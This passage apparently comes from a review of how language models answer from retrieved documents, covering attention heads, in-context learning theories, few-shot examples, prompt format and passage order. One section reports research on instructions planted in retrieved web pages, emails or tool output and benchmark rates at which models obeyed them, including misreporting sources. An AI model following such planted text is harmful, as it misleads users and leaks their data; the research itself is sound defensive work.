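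The attention of these heads can also rank passages. On Natural Questions, BM25's ranking scored 30.5 out of 100. Reordering the passages by the heads' attention in Llama-3.1-8B raised the score to 57.2.

In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured each head's attention to the relevant document while the model wrote its answer, whether or not the head copied a token. They gave 20 documents per question to Llama-3.2-3B, only one of which was relevant, and called the highest-scoring heads contextual heads. Only 5 of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the model's top 20 retrieval heads.

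Zhu and colleagues looked at questions that the model could answer from the relevant document alone. When it also answered correctly with all 20 documents, the top contextual head gave 29% of its attention to the relevant document and 12.5% to the distractor that got the most. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 11% and 20%. To test whether attention caused the difference, they raised or lowered the attention that the top 20 contextual heads gave to the relevant document:

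| Prompt | Attention to the relevant document | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 19 distractors only | – | 27.6 |
| All 20 documents | Lowered | 32.0 |
| All 20 documents | Unchanged | 59 |
| Relevant document only | Unchanged | 84.7 |
| All 20 documents | Raised | 91.6 |

The researchers could make the relevant document almost useless, or more useful than it was before the change, by changing 20 of the model's 672 heads. The result is strong causal evidence, but the method isn't a practical fix because they had to specify which document was relevant. A learned adjustment that didn't need this information raised the score from 59.4 to 67.1.

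All these lists rank heads by their average behavior. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded which heads copied each token in five models of 3 to 13 billion weights. The text contained a hidden string of random characters, which the models couldn't have known from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 different heads did so at least once. Of the heads that copied at either of two neighboring steps, only about 28% did so at both.

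When Lin and colleagues switched off 20 of the heads active at each step, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Other heads started copying, including some with high average scores, but they couldn't make up for the loss. Switching off a similar number of heads with high average scores did less damage, partly because the researchers chose the active heads by checking which ones had just copied the right token. Still, a fixed list leaves out heads that the model needs for particular tokens.

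The model's internal state at one token also predicted which heads would copy the next token, with a correlation of 0.93. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of planning. A simpler explanation is that a model in the middle of copying a string usually continues copying it.

Finding the right text isn't always enough for a model to answer correctly. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that as the prompt grew, query-focused heads in Qwen3-8B still ranked the right line near the top but gave it a smaller share of attention, while accuracy fell.

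Researchers need access to a model's internals for these experiments, so they mostly use open-weight models, which are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Attention heads in the largest models may not function the same way.

### Recalling a fact instead of reading it

In the closed-book condition, "Tbilisi" isn't in the prompt, so no head can copy it. Researchers often assume that the feed-forward networks store facts like this. Wu and colleagues assume this too, but they didn't test it.

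A model relies on its retrieval heads when it answers from documents. Switching these heads off in Mistral-7B lowered its F1 score on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23.1%, but had little effect on general knowledge and math tests when it answered directly. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its scores on these tests fell as well. Reasoning in steps requires going back to the question and to earlier steps, so a model may need retrieval heads even without documents.

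Function-vector heads may matter more for recall than for reading. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested this in models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They used 17 recall tasks, such as naming a country's currency, and 16 reading tasks, in which the answer depends on a text in the prompt. For each task, they recorded the heads' outputs on prompts with examples, then added these outputs to the model's computation on prompts without examples. This clearly improved recall, but the effect on reading was smaller and less consistent. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads for recall were largely different from those for reading.

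This evidence is causal, but the tasks don't clearly separate recall from reading. The reading tasks were mostly text classification, such as deciding whether a post contains hate speech, which is quite different from finding a fact in a passage. Some of the recall tasks, such as capitalizing a word, didn't require a stored fact.

A model can also have a fact in its weights and fail to use it when the prompt has an unfamiliar form. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," which a model should continue with "Greece". The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer from the examples that it should name a country, then recall the right one.

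The researchers taught two-layer models artificial facts about 256 subjects. The models could complete these facts in the format of their training text, but scored close to zero on prompts like the Parthenon one. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half the subjects, the models answered correctly about the other half. A retrieved passage can avoid this problem by putting the answer in the prompt.

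The answer in a passage may also differ from the one in the weights, if the document contradicts what the model learned in training.

### Two theories of in-context learning

Studies of heads show which parts of a model matter, but they don't explain what the model as a whole is computing. One theory is that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference, which Sang Michael Xie and others proposed in 2021. On this view, the model has learned many tasks in training, and it uses the prompt to work out which one it is facing:

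```
p(y | prompt) = Σ p(y | prompt, z) · p(z | prompt)
```

Here y is the next token and z is a possible task. "Implicit" means that the model predicts as if it were doing this calculation, even if no part of it stores a list of tasks.

Suppose the example "Niagara Falls, Canada" is ten times as likely when the task is to name the country as when it is to name something associated with the place. If the two tasks start out equally likely, one example changes the odds to 10 to 1 in favor of the country task, and three examples like it change them to 1,000 to 1.

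The theory therefore predicts that examples help mainly by identifying a task the model already knows. A document can do this too, but it mostly adds a fact. Once the model has identified the task as answering from the passage, p(y | prompt, z) should give "Tbilisi" a high probability. The theory doesn't explain how the model gets "Tbilisi" from the passage, but retrieval heads help explain this.

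The main objection is that the theory rules out very little if any behavior can count as a task from training. Models copied random strings in Lin and colleagues' tests, and the small models that Wang and colleagues studied could learn from examples with swapped labels, where the correct answer for hate speech was "non-hate". A defender of the theory can explain both results by adding "copy a string" and "swap the labels" to the list of known tasks.

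Another theory is that attention does something similar to training on the examples, without changing the weights. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which measures the model's errors on examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. For a simple model that predicts y = W · x, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the prediction for a new input x by:

```
Δy = (η/N) · Σ (y_i − W · x_i) · (x_i · x)
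```

The N examples have inputs x_i and answers y_i, and η sets the step size. The formula looks like attention without the exponential and the division that turn scores into shares. The inner product x_i · x is the score, and the error y_i − W · x_i is the value.

For example, suppose W starts at 0, η is 0.2, and two examples have inputs 1 and 2 with answers 2 and 4. The errors are 2 and 4, and for a new input of 3, the scores are 3 and 6. The prediction moves from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, halfway to the right answer of 6.

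In *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended this theory to documents. In their version, each example pairs features of a question and a document with an answer. They proved that one layer of simplified attention can change a prediction exactly as one step of gradient descent on these examples would. When they trained such a layer on artificial data, it behaved almost identically to the one in their proof.

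In this form, the theory applies only to solved examples. A document without an answer gives the model no error to correct, so a zero-shot prompt produces no learning step, however many passages it contains. The theory may explain how a model learns from examples to use documents better, but not how it answers from a passage without examples.

The main objection is that real language models don't use this simplified attention and also have nonlinear layers. Li and colleagues tested small transformers with nonlinear layers on real data. The transformers matched gradient descent closely on bicycle-sharing data, but less closely on California house prices, where some values were extreme. Li and colleagues don't claim that language models literally perform gradient descent while answering. They also used the theory to design a trained add-on that improved question answering in two language models,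 but that doesn't show that the models do anything similar without it.

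## What do instructions and worked examples add to the documents?

A prompt for answering from documents has to make the task clear, show the form of the answer, and supply the knowledge the answer needs. In the zero-shot chess prompt, the line "Answer the question from the passages below" makes the task clear, and the passages supply the knowledge. Nothing shows what form the answer should take, so the model could answer "Tbilisi", "Tbilisi, Georgia" or a full sentence. In the few-shot version, the examples about a tiger and a coffee company make the task clear and show the form, but they supply no knowledge about chess.

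The division isn't strict, because an instruction can also set the answer's form ("give only the name of the city"), and so can a passage if the model copies a short name from it. This may be why passages helped LLaMA-13B much more in Ram and colleagues' test, which had no worked examples, than in Shi and colleagues' test, which included them.

### Training a model to follow instructions

An instruction does little for a model that has only learned to continue text. After a question, such a model may write another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Examples prevent this because after several questions with answers, the most likely continuation is another answer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 was much worse at answering questions about a given passage (reading comprehension) without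 examples than with them.

Their remedy was instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. They used a model with 137 billion weights and wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets. To check whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, they sorted the datasets into 12 groups of similar tasks and tested the model only on groups left out of its training.

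The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 of them it also beat GPT-3 with examples, although GPT-3 is larger. When the researchers trained the model on the same tasks without the instructions, it did substantially worse on new tasks, so training on the tasks alone wasn't enough. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but that limit seems specific to models from 2021, since much smaller instruction-tuned models now solve math problems best without examples.

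InstructGPT also learned from people's judgments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people compared the model's outputs, and further training made the outputs they preferred more likely. The resulting model followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3. Prompts with documents often include such constraints, for instance to use only the passages or to admit when they don't contain the answer. With a model trained like this, one sentence can often replace a set of examples, which is why most people can now use documents zero-shot.

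### Do the answers in the examples have to be right?

Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review to label. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that such examples worked almost as well with random labels as with correct ones.

"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, using two ways of computing each model's choice, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Examples with correct labels usually helped a great deal. Replacing those labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

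Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. So the examples mainly showed what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how the prompt was laid out. This fits the theory that examples help a model identify a task it already knows.

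But random labels give the model no other rule to learn, and in a task with two labels, about half of them are still correct. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label instead, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero.

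The accuracy of one of the strongest models, a version of InstructGPT, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so the model mostly followed the reversed labels. Small models hardly changed their answers. None of the original GPT-3 models fell clearly below chance, not even the largest, which was also the largest model Min and colleagues had tested. The two studies are therefore compatible. Stronger models use the labels if the labels follow a consistent rule.

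Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow reversed labels. Accuracy on the original labels fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM, but never below chance for its instruction-tuned version. The tuned version was better, however, at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". It apparently relied more on a label's ordinary meaning when the label had one.

Small models still fail this test. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), about 52% of their answers on two sets of reviews matched the reversed labels, which is close to chance. The paper also emphasizes a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate is zero by definition because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

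These tasks all have a short list of possible answers, but questions about documents usually don't. The results suggest that one wrong answer among the examples won't ruin a prompt. A consistent fault is riskier with a strong model. If every example answer adds a fact that isn't in its passage, the model may learn to do the same.

### Examples next to documents

Few studies compare zero-shot and few-shot prompts with the same documents. *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Chouhan and Gertz, 2025) does so for patients' questions about their hospital treatment. Llama-3.3-70B had to answer from numbered sentences in the clinical notes and cite the sentences it used. The zero-shot prompt gave detailed rules, including where to place each citation, and the one-shot prompt added one solved case.

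| Prompt | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Relevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| One example | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Citation precision is the share of cited sentences that annotators had marked as essential. F1 also accounts for essential sentences the model missed, and relevance compares the answer's text with the essential sentences. The example improved the citations but left relevance unchanged.

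The test had only 20 cases, and the example was one of them, which may have raised the score slightly. The example answer wrongly gives the rupture of the patient's aneurysm as the cause of the aneurysm, but the citations still improved, much as Min and colleagues' results would suggest.

The competition's organizers used the same model with no example and scored 0.36 overall, slightly above the 0.35 of Chouhan and Gertz's one-shot system when both systems received all the notes. The organizers' program checked each answer and prompted the model again, up to five times, if the answer was too long or had no valid citation. Checking the form of answers with ordinary code may therefore serve the same purpose as an example, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

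More examples don't reliably help. *Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested prompts with zero, three and six examples for grading students' answers. Without examples, retrieved knowledge helped on nearly every combination of question and grading criterion. With three, it helped on seven of the nine combinations, and for one question it seemed to become redundant. A graded answer shows what a good answer contains, so the examples here supplied knowledge as well as form. Increasing the examples from three to six helped in some cases and hurt in others. In *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026), ChatGPT usually wrote better highlights of research papers with more examples, but on one dataset it did best with just one, perhaps because the examples there were too different from the test papers.

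In *MRAG-Suite*, Ji (2025) compared 12 prompt designs on questions about photographs, slides and documents, and concluded that the best number of examples depends on the task. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to the paper's appendix, none of the prompts compared contained examples. The labels for three and six examples refer to different wordings.

For yes-or-no questions about a given passage, examples may add nothing. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 such questions from the BoolQ dataset. It scored 90.0% without examples and between 88.0% and 88.5% with 100 to 300 of them, a difference of three or four questions. On elementary math questions, which come without a passage, 100 examples raised the score from 54.5% to 62.5%.

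### Stronger models

As models improve, examples seem to matter less, at least on tasks without documents. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that part of the apparent benefit of examples in math came from the scoring software. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer in a box, but the software took the last number in the output as the answer, and without examples the two often differed. After the researchers fixed the scoring, Qwen2.5 models did as well or better without examples in most tests. For the largest of these models, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B, reasoned better with examples.

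Models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer may need examples even less. In *Absurd World* (2026), such models perfectly solved logic puzzles with altered real-world rules without examples, and adding examples lowered scores overall. The paper's explanation for this is speculative. Even well-chosen examples can do harm. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) tested settings where prompts with examples already did worse than a prompt without any. Replacing random examples with similar ones retrieved for each problem cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%, though the choice of settings makes this an extreme result.

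None of these tests of stronger models included documents in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about how models use retrieved text. Still, a strong model probably doesn't need five examples to learn that it should answer from a passage. An example is more likely to help when the required output format is unusual, such as the citation marks in the clinical task.

### What examples with their own evidence cost

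An example for a document task normally needs a document too. *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes prompts in which each example comes with its own large set of retrieved documents, so that the model can learn from them how to pick out what is relevant. With n examples, k passages per example and t tokens per passage, the added length is:

```
added tokens = n · k · t = 5 · 10 · 150 = 7,500
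```

The ten passages for the real question take 1,500 tokens. Five examples with ten passages each add another 7,500, making the evidence in the prompt six times as long. GPT-3's entire context window was 2,048 tokens. Current windows are much larger, but the extra tokens still cost money. At $1 per million input tokens, the examples add three-quarters of a cent per question, or $7,500 for a million questions.

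The same 7,500 tokens could hold 50 more passages for the real question. That may be a better use of them if search often misses the right passage, though extra passages also bring distractors. Five examples with one passage each take only 750 tokens, but they don't show the model how to choose among ten passages.

Examples require less computation than their length suggests if they are the same for every question and come at the start of the prompt. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so software can compute them once for the examples and reuse them for each question.

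### Reasoning before answering

Many prompts also ask the model to reason before it answers. One template in *RAGBench* (2024), a benchmark for systems that answer from documents, includes the line "Think step by step and explain your reasoning, quoting the documents when necessary." Reasoning written before the answer can affect it because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written.

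Suppose the question is how many years passed between Aronian's two World Cup wins. The model can write down 2017 from Passage 1 and 2005 from Passage 2, then subtract and answer 12. If the answer has to come first, the model must find both dates and subtract them before it has written anything, and an explanation afterwards comes too late to correct a mistake.

There is less to gain when one sentence answers the question. In Ji's comparison, models did best on two of six datasets when told to outline their evidence and reasoning first. On the other four, which were about scholarly pages, scanned documents, plots and slides, they did best when told to answer directly. Ji suggests that reasoning helps when a search returns a lot of text, and that direct answers are enough when the material is already focused. This is plausible, but one of the two datasets where reasoning did best is made up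 of questions about photographs. The rankings are also averages over six models, which may hide differences between them.

Reasoning first can even make answers worse. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how models reason from general statements that have exceptions, again without documents. Models that scored above 75% when answering directly lost an average of 11 points when asked to reason step by step, though the effect varied widely. Some very weak models improved a great deal.

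Reasoning models do this without being asked, so the instruction is probably redundant for them. Specifying what the reasoning should cover, such as which passages are relevant, may still be useful.

### Telling instructions from document text

Retrieved documents can contain their own instructions. A recipe includes sentences like "Preheat the oven", and someone may add a sentence to a web page hoping that an AI system will obey it. The model receives the developer's instructions, the question and the documents as one stream of tokens. Software usually puts markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and attention can take information from any part of the stream. The model has to learn in training which sentences to follow and which to treat only as material for the answer.

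Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions so that the higher one takes priority when two conflict. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the common three-level version, which ranks the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) first, the user's message second, and the output of tools, including search results, last.

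*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's job into three steps: identifying the instructions in the prompt, working out which ones no higher instruction overrides, and writing a response that follows only those. Going beyond what the user authorized also counts as a conflict, so a command on a web page isn't valid merely because nobody prohibited it. The ranking is less useful if a program pastes the passages into the user's message, as in the chess prompt, because the passages then have the same rank as the question and only wording and layout separate them.

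*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. When a user's request went against the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When an email, file, web page or other tool output contained an instruction the user hadn't given, they resisted it 69.6% of the time. They passed 98.3% of comparable tool-based tests that had no conflict, so the planted instructions caused most of the failures.

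In some tests, the system prompt also warned the model not to trust tool output. The table gives the percentage of planted instructions that models resisted:

| Model | No warning | Short warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.2 | 95.4 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0 | 63.7 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.6 | 32.4 | 40.2 |
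| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 76.2 |

A warning helped Grok a great deal and Qwen not at all, so it can't replace training. Open-weight models did worse on average than closed ones (55.5% against 79.3%), though Gemma 4 was an exception.

For answers from documents, the results by type of instruction are more worrying than the average. Models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose or send information, 49.8% of attempts to change the form of the answer, such as its language, and 45.4% of instructions to misreport what the source contained. A system could therefore protect private data fairly well and still misreport a document to the reader.

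To get a perfect score, the model only had to avoid following the planted instruction, so in some tests a refusal counted as a success. McCauley and colleagues also generated the conflicts from fixed templates, and an attacker who adapts to a particular model might succeed more often.

Some systems need more than three levels of priority, for instance if they combine instructions from several people, programs and AI agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on such prompts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% right. GPT-5.4 got 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for its predecessor, GPT-5, on conflicts between two levels.

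## How much do the wording, layout and order of the prompt change the answer?

The instructions and examples compared so far gave the model different information. Two prompts can also contain the same information and differ only in a colon, a heading or the order of the passages. Most people would answer both the same way, but a language model receives a different sequence of tokens for each, so its attention heads compute different scores and its answer can change.

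To measure this sensitivity, researchers write several prompts that ought to be equivalent and run each one on the same questions. The simplest summary is the spread:

```
spread = max m(p_i, D) − min m(p_i, D)
```

Here m(p_i, D) is the score of prompt p_i on the question set D, so the spread is the best prompt's score minus the worst prompt's.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used a grammar to generate prompts that differ in format but not in wording. Each field in a prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The grammar changes the separators, spacing, capital letters and list numbering. For each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, the researchers sampled ten formats and kept the examples and their order fixed.

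The median spread was 7.5 points, but several tasks had spreads of more than 70. One task asks what kind of stereotype a short passage contains. Removing two colons from its format raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%:

```
passage:<text>          passage <text>
 answer:<text>           answer <text>
```

Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't remove the effect of prompt format. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a maximum spread of 56.

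Sclar and colleagues found no general rule for choosing a good format. When they changed a format in two small steps, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in only about a third of cases, as it would if the accuracies were randomly shuffled. A format that worked well for one model didn't reliably work well for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least 2 points in another.

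### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Most of those results came from comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers, without letting it write one. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates, scoring the same tasks both by probability and by having another language model judge the written answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open-weight models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

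*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 outputs from four models, also reports that accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer. Sensitivity to format differed sharply between models. If the next step in a system is a program, an answer it can't read is a failure even when a person would have understood it.

Individual answers can also change with the template even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under 12 templates. The verdict was the same under all 12 for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On the rest, the template determined whether the answer was right, but the gains and losses largely canceled out in the average.

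*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The interaction between wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability in scores on individual questions. Different wordings work better for different questions, and few are best or worst throughout. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could miss this effect, even though it can change the answer to a user's question.

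Most of these tests had no retrieved passages, but the layout of retrieved documents also affects the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that accuracy changed substantially when identical content was separated by different delimiters. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) compares ways of writing out retrieved facts. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, splitting passages into separate facts in JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks, lowered the score by 7.8 points. Switching from JSON to Markdown, a lighter text format, raised the score by 8.6 points and used 28% to 36% fewer input tokens. The paper attributes the loss to missing connections between the separated facts, but the recovery with Markdown suggests that the JSON syntax was also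 a problem.

### Evidence before the question, or after it?

The few-shot prompts for Gopher put the evidence first, then the question, then the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues found that swapping the evidence and the question lowered scores on all four of their datasets, though they gave no figures. They suspected that the cause was the greater distance between question and answer, since language models had trouble using information from far back in the prompt.

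*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on causal attention, which lets each token take information only from earlier ones. If the question comes before the passage, the question's vectors can't contain information from the passage, though the last token of the prompt can still attend to both. The paper compares question-first and passage-first prompts on multiple-choice questions about a passage, using models with causal attention and models whose tokens can also take information from later ones.

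Putting the question first also has an advantage, because the passage's tokens can then take information from it. This seems to help when the task is mainly a search. In one test in *Lost in the Middle*, the model has to find the string paired with a given key among up to 300 pairs of random strings. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell as low as 45.6% with the key at the end, but was perfect with the key both before and after the data. Repeating the question this way made little difference when the model answered ordinary questions about passages. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of finding a given item in a long text, GPT-5 mini found 63.3% of targets in the last third of the text when the query came first and 48.3% when it came last.

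Putting the evidence before the question is therefore a reasonable default for answering from passages. For finding one item in a long list, stating the query both before and after the list is worth trying and adds few tokens.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known experiment on passage order is in *Lost in the Middle*. It used 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages that a retriever ranked highest among those without the answer. The researchers moved the answer passage from place to place and left the rest of the prompt as it was. An output counted as right if it contained a reference answer. These are the results with 20 passages, in percent:

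| Model | Closed-book | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored high when the answer was near the start or end of the documents and low when it was in the middle. Moving the answer from first to tenth place lowered its score by 22 points, leaving it worse than with no documents. Claude-1.3 and MPT varied by less than 5 points, and LongChat mainly favored the start. The dip in the middle remained when random passages replaced the distractors, so confusion between similar passages wasn't the only cause.

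The effect of position also depends on the model. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters did best only with text at the end of the prompt, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did best with text at either end. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end, and in long prompts many did better with the answer in the middle than at the start.

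Recent models find simple facts much more reliably. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found them with high accuracy at every position, even when the prompt nearly filled its context window. In one *TimeStampEval* setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95% and 98% wherever the target was. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 57% for targets in the first third to zero for those in the last third.

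A model that can find a fact anywhere in a prompt may still fail to use material from the middle when it has to reason. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on problems surrounded by filler text, and some did far worse when the relevant material was in the middle, with a drop of up to 76 points for MiMo-v2-Flash. In four newer releases, the gap narrowed when the filler included solutions, and at 64,000 tokens three of the four were within 6 points of their accuracy at the end position. When the filler contained only questions, all four still did worse with the material in the middle.

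### Does position matter with real search results?

*Lost in the Middle* changed the position of only the answer passage. A real search may return several good passages or none, along with distractors that benefit just as much from a favorable position. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) moved both good passages and distractors.

A passage's "distracting effect" is the probability that a model answers the question when shown only that passage and told to abstain if it doesn't contain the answer. A passage without the answer counted as a hard distractor if this probability was above 0.8. More than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results from the neural retrievers, and better retrievers returned more harmful ones.

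With one relevant passage and four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7%, depending on where the relevant passage was. Adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, and the drop was larger when the distractor came last than when it was in the middle.

The researchers then arranged the top five search results in five ways. They knew from the controlled tests which positions each model favored. The table gives accuracy averaged over three datasets, with 500 questions from each:

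| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranking, best first | 68.5 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Reversed, best nearest the question | 71.3 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Shuffled | 71.0 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Top results in favored positions | 71.7 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Top results where distractors do least harm | 70.8 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 75.5 |

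No arrangement differed significantly from shuffling. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that search puts both the best passages and the worst distractors near the top, so a position that favors one also favors the other. Still, the reversed order, which puts the best passage nearest the question, beat the ordinary search ranking for all four models, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. The four comparisons used the same questions, so they aren't independent evidence, but reversing the order takes almost no effort.

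The position of the answer within a passage can also affect retrieval, before the language model receives any text. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares retrievers trained on passages with answers at different positions. Each retriever favored passages with the answer in the same position as in its training data, and the accuracy of the final answers showed the same bias. Training on answers from all positions reduced this sensitivity to position by 77% to 84%.

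### A small case with changing winners

In *M-RAG*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both prompt order and passage order in one system. Before any questions arrive, a language model reads each document and writes short records. Each record has a key for searching, a longer text for the answering model and a pointer to its place in the document. For each question, the system finds the best-matching keys and puts their texts in the prompt, up to a token limit.

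The researchers rearranged the sections of the prompt that extracts the records. Prompt A is the original. Prompt B swaps the output format with the critical requirements, and Prompt C moves the explanation of the keys below those requirements. These are F1 scores out of 100 for Qasper, which has questions about scientific papers:

| Token limit | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
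| 128 | 18.06 | 18.66 | 17.34 |
| 256 | 22.10 | 22.26 | 21.05 |
| 384 | 23.70 | 23.70 | 23.18 |
| 512 | 26.12 | 25.34 | 25.71 |
| 640 | 26.93 | 25.60 | 27.11 |

Each prompt is best or tied for best at some limit, and the largest gap is 1.5 points. These results fit Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the order of the sections matters little.

They also compared sorting the retrieved texts by their position in the document and by their similarity to the question. They found that document order generally suited Qasper and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles. Similarity order was more useful for NarrativeQA, which is about stories. But with a neural retriever and a limit of 640 tokens, the winner also depended on whether the extraction prompt contained an example:

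| Dataset | Example in extraction prompt | Document order | Similarity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | No | 14.59 | 14.76 |
| | Yes | 13.81 | 13.57 |
| Qasper | No | 24.56 | 26.55 |
| | Yes | 26.93 | 26.90 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | No | 34.94 | 35.82 |
| | Yes | 39.48 | 35.60 |

Similarity order scored higher than document order on all three datasets when the prompt had no example, and lower on all three when it had one. At a limit of 384 tokens, document order scored higher even on NarrativeQA. With BM25 retrieval and a limit of 640 tokens, similarity order scored higher in five of the six comparisons. These results look more like small differences that change direction from one setting to another than a rule about types of document.

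### Telling an effect from noise

A test uses a sample of questions, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this difference. For a score p on n questions, each either right or wrong, it is:

```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.7 × 0.3 / 500 ) ≈ 0.02
```

At 70% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, and a 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. If two prompts were tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between them would be nearly 3 points, so a 3-point gap would be weak evidence that one prompt is better.

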